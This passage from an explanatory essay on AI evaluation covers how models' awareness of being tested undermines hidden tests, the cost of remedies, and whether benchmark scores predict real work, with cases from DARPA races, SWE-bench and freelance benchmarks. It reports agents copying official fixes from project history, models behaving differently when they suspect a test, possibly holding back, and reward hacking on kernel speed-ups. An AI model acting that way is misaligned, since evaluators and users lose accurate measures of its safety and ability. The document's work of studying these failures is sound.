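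Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested also give mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed this awareness in Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting the model's internal activity. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in tests that gave it the opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on open models' answers. Both results can be right if the remarks themselves don't cause the behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

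Hidden tasks alone therefore can't establish that an agent behaved as it ordinarily would. This matters less for tests of ability, because an agent that solves a hidden problem without a shortcut can solve it whether or not it recognised the test. A failure, though, could mean that the agent held back. It matters more for tests of whether an agent respects limits or reports its work honestly. If suspicion did cause the difference in DeepSeek's behaviour, a test that it always recognised would show an unsafe rate of 24%, while the rate in real use could be 39%. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

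### What the remedies cost

The safest place for hidden tests is a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The evaluator copies the finished work there after the run and scores it, which would have prevented the problem in the Ansible task. This requires a second environment that matches the first, because correct work may fail if the scoring machine has a different version of some program. A separate machine also doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere.

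In another SWE-bench Pro task, Shao and colleagues found that the agent had copied the official repair from the project's public history. Blocking internet access would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the agent from reading documentation, as programmers constantly do. A test of web research can't block access, so its evaluators need new questions whose answers nobody has published, and these take experts much longer to write. Evaluators who block access have to check that the block works, as Anthropic learned from the tests in which its models had internet access by mistake.

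It takes less work to give each run a fresh copy of the project without earlier versions, logs or hidden data, as Askarbekuly and colleagues did in their second study. But a project's history often explains why its code looks the way it does, so removing it makes the task less like ordinary maintenance. Starting afresh also doesn't suit a test of agents meant to learn from one job to the next.

Reviewing the run records can reveal shortcuts that isolation failed to prevent, but a thorough review is expensive. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in credits for AI models. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so run records, though the credits also paid for experiments. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The automated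 audit by Shao and colleagues costs less because its judge reads only selected passages, but it missed nearly a quarter of the copied solutions in the hand-labelled sample.

Outside reviewers also depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

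None of these measures hides a test from a model that recognises it by how the task looks. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and letting the model being tested write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this still leaves traces. Models' judgements depended on who had written the original conversation, even after the researchers replaced its last nine messages. They recommend measuring models' awareness of being tested alongside every safety test. This requires records of real use for comparison, and public collections are unlikely to match the conversations that any one company's model has.

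Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have for commercial models.

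## Do results on hidden tests predict performance elsewhere?

Suppose a delivery robot earns eight of ten points on an unfamiliar street, in a test kept hidden from both the robot and its developer. The score is free of overfitting, so the robot should do about as well on other streets of the same kind under the same scoring rule. But the town that wants to buy the robot needs to know how many customers will be satisfied next winter. The evaluator never tested the robot on ice, and the scorer gave a point for every parcel left at the right door, even if it lay in a puddle. The score may therefore predict customer satisfaction poorly, and checking this requires comparing results on the test with results elsewhere.

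### From the qualifying event to the desert

In 2005, DARPA compared teams' scores before its desert race with their performance in it. It had scored the teams on a five-minute video, on a site visit where each vehicle made three runs on a 200-metre course, and at the qualifying event. DARPA reported to Congress that all three results correlated with performance in the race, and described the correlation for the qualifying event as high. It concluded that its selection methods were valid.

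DARPA gave no coefficients. Its table of results lists how far each vehicle drove in the desert but not its qualifying score, so readers can't check the claim. The starting order gives some indication, because the best qualifiers generally went first. H1ghlander started first and finished third, and Stanley started second and won. But Mojavaton, the first vehicle to attempt the qualifying course, completed it and then covered only 23 miles in the desert.

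By race day, DARPA had cut the field from 195 applicants to 23. Removing weak teams usually lowers a correlation, because the remaining teams differ less and luck has more influence on their order. A high correlation among the 23 is therefore more impressive than the same correlation among all 195. But the 20 teams that DARPA rejected after the qualifying event never drove the desert route, so nobody knows whether any of them would have finished. Starting first may also have helped the best qualifiers, since they had more daylight and fewer stranded vehicles ahead of them.

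The qualifying event was a poor guide to how many vehicles would finish the race, even though it resembled the race closely. It ended three days earlier, the same vehicles took part, and its course included a cattle gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Twenty-three teams completed at least one qualifying run, but only five vehicles completed the race.

This may be largely because the race was about 53 times as long as the 2.5-mile qualifying course. If the risk of failure is the same on every stretch, a vehicle that completes the qualifying course 99% of the time will finish the race about 59% of the time (0.99^53). One that completes it 97% of the time will finish the race only about 20% of the time. Three qualifying runs are too few to distinguish these vehicles, because each would usually complete all three.

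### From the races to robotaxis

Getting from the races to a taxi service took much longer. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. The project later became Waymo, which began offering the public rides with no driver on board in part of the Phoenix area on 8 October 2020. That was exactly 15 years after the second desert race and almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge.

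The races had left many necessary abilities untested. In 2005 the vehicles raced in daylight and met no ordinary traffic or pedestrians. DARPA also gave them a speed limit for every stretch, from 10 mph where it considered higher speeds unsafe to 40 mph on the dry lake bed. The 2007 race still had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and its professional drivers knew that robots were on the course. Neither race included passengers or the floods and school buses that later led to Waymo recalls.

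A single day's racing also provides little evidence about rare failures. The 23 vehicles in the 2005 race drove a total of 1,112 miles and 18 failed to finish, or about one failure every 62 miles. Stanley drove 132 miles without failing, a distance a busy taxi can cover in a day. A vehicle that fails every 44 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

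The ranking also predicted poorly which technology would matter later. Team DAD's vehicle covered only 26 miles in 2005, but it carried a new rotating laser sensor. Boss and Junior used later versions of that sensor in 2007, as did Google's early cars. The races helped bring about robotaxis by training people and testing equipment, but a good result did not show that a vehicle was almost ready for city streets.

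### Research agents on other benchmarks

An evaluator can run the same software agent on several benchmarks to see whether an advantage on one carries over to the others. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds agents that improve programs, tested such agents this way in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In their system, one agent repeatedly rewrote another's harness without changing its model. Each new version worked on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget and could see one score as it worked. The system kept the new version only if it beat the best one so far on hidden data.

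In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. But the system had used the hidden score to choose the best of 100 versions, so luck may have contributed to the 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the starting version, version 47 and version 85, the final one, on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

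| Benchmark | Starting version | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: 10 optimisation problems from programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: 22 machine learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: 18 machine learning research tasks | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
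| WeatherBench 2: one weather-forecasting task | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Version 85 beat the starting version on all four benchmarks, so its gains were not limited to the tasks used for selection. Its advantage over the human-designed agent carried over less well. It was clear on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The advantage in weather forecasting looks large and is the most interesting result because the selection tasks included nothing similar. But it is based on three runs of one task, and the human-designed agent's results varied widely.

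Improvement on the selection tasks also did not always mean improvement elsewhere. Version 85 scored higher than version 47 on the selection tasks, but it was clearly better only on ALE-Bench.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether gains on a test carried over to use. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and could see only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train AI models. They counted a case as reward hacking, meaning a better score without the intended benefit, if less than half of the speed-up remained or the kernel crashed. The rate was 55% for the starting version, 32% for version 85 and 39% for the human-designed agent. The last two rates differ by only three of the 38 cases.

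Srikanth and colleagues hoped that version 47 would also be better than the human-designed agent at rewriting other agents, so they compared the two in that role. After three runs each, the average selection scores were 0.780 and 0.782. They call this inconclusive because results varied between runs and more runs would have cost too much. An agent that is better at research tasks is therefore not necessarily better at improving research agents.

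### Code that passes its tests

All of these benchmarks use automatic scorers, so the results don't show whether people would accept the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed solutions to 95 of its tasks. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four examined 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. Most of the AI changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

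The maintainers would have accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR used that figure as its baseline. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model's adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

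The size of the gap depends on how reliable the baseline is. Some maintainers may have recognised the human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the adjusted gap too large. But METR also helped the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing debugging files the agents had left behind.

METR also found that acceptance had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but considered this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not apply to agents of late 2026.

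### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The researchers bought most of the projects from the freelancers who had done them. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours, and their median price was $200. The researchers kept 230 of them private.

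Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that they judged the projects accurately. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The check that Mazeika and colleagues made on every accepted project is better evidence that the successes were real, though it would not have revealed good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

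Scores have since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months after the first results, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) reports that this was still the top score on 7 September 2026. Better models may not explain the whole increase, because the harness also gained a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose model calls cost more, and $50 for the others.

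### Is the automatic scorer to blame?

Automatic scoring is the best-supported explanation for the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments in METR's study. The tests were run on the same changes that the maintainers reviewed, so differences between the benchmark's tasks and other tasks can't explain the gap.

Some changes that passed the tests did not work. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an audit of 251 changes by one agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Another audit, covering three systems, found that an average of 7.8% of the passing changes were wrong. These shares are much smaller than METR's rejection rate, but maintainers also rejected changes that broke other code or did not meet the project's standards. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that passing the tests shows only that the code does what those tests check.

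Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular solution, and these tests may reject other valid ones. METR checked a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 tasks. In that sample, overly strict tests did little to offset overly lenient ones.

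The freelance projects provide separate evidence about scorers. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted the same overall share of four earlier agents' work as human evaluators did. When used on two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times as much as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators.

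One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it made was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

### Are the tasks unlike real work?

The choice of tasks limits how far any score generalizes to other tasks, though it doesn't explain METR's gap. The human-written solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while those in an earlier METR study of harder tasks changed more than 500. In the audit of 251 changes, the task description contained the complete solution in about a third of cases.

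Programming results are also a poor guide to other kinds of work. Among the freelance projects, agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisations for the web. The Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success did not fall as projects took people longer. METR's time horizon relies on such a decline, so a model with an 11-hour time horizon in programming may complete far fewer than half of the freelance jobs that take a person 11 hours.

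Even these projects represent only part of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to a client or working in a team, and some kinds of work that would have been hard to evaluate. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

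### Would colleagues have closed the gap?

An agent in METR's study had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments. The human changes in the comparison had already gone through this process. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

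Many of the rejected changes seem to have needed more than a quick correction. METR tried a more generous standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. This should have closed much of the gap if most rejected changes had needed only small corrections, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores. However, "80% of the way" is a subjective judgement.

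The evidence that human help raises success on freelance work is weaker. Yanakiev repeats a claim by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that pairing an agent with a human expert increased completion rates by up to 70%. That figure is only the best case, and Upwork makes money when clients hire people. Many of the agents' failures in the first freelance tests also had little to do with a lack of advice. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 17.6% of submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, an error an agent should be able to notice without asking anyone.

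Feedback also helps only if the agent can use it. For example, the research agents whose papers were rejected never redesigned their experiments in response to criticism. A follow-up to METR's study could give the agents the maintainers' comments, allow one revision and have other maintainers review the result. If acceptance rose sharply, the lack of feedback would explain much of the gap, but if it hardly changed, the agents would probably need to get better at the work itself.
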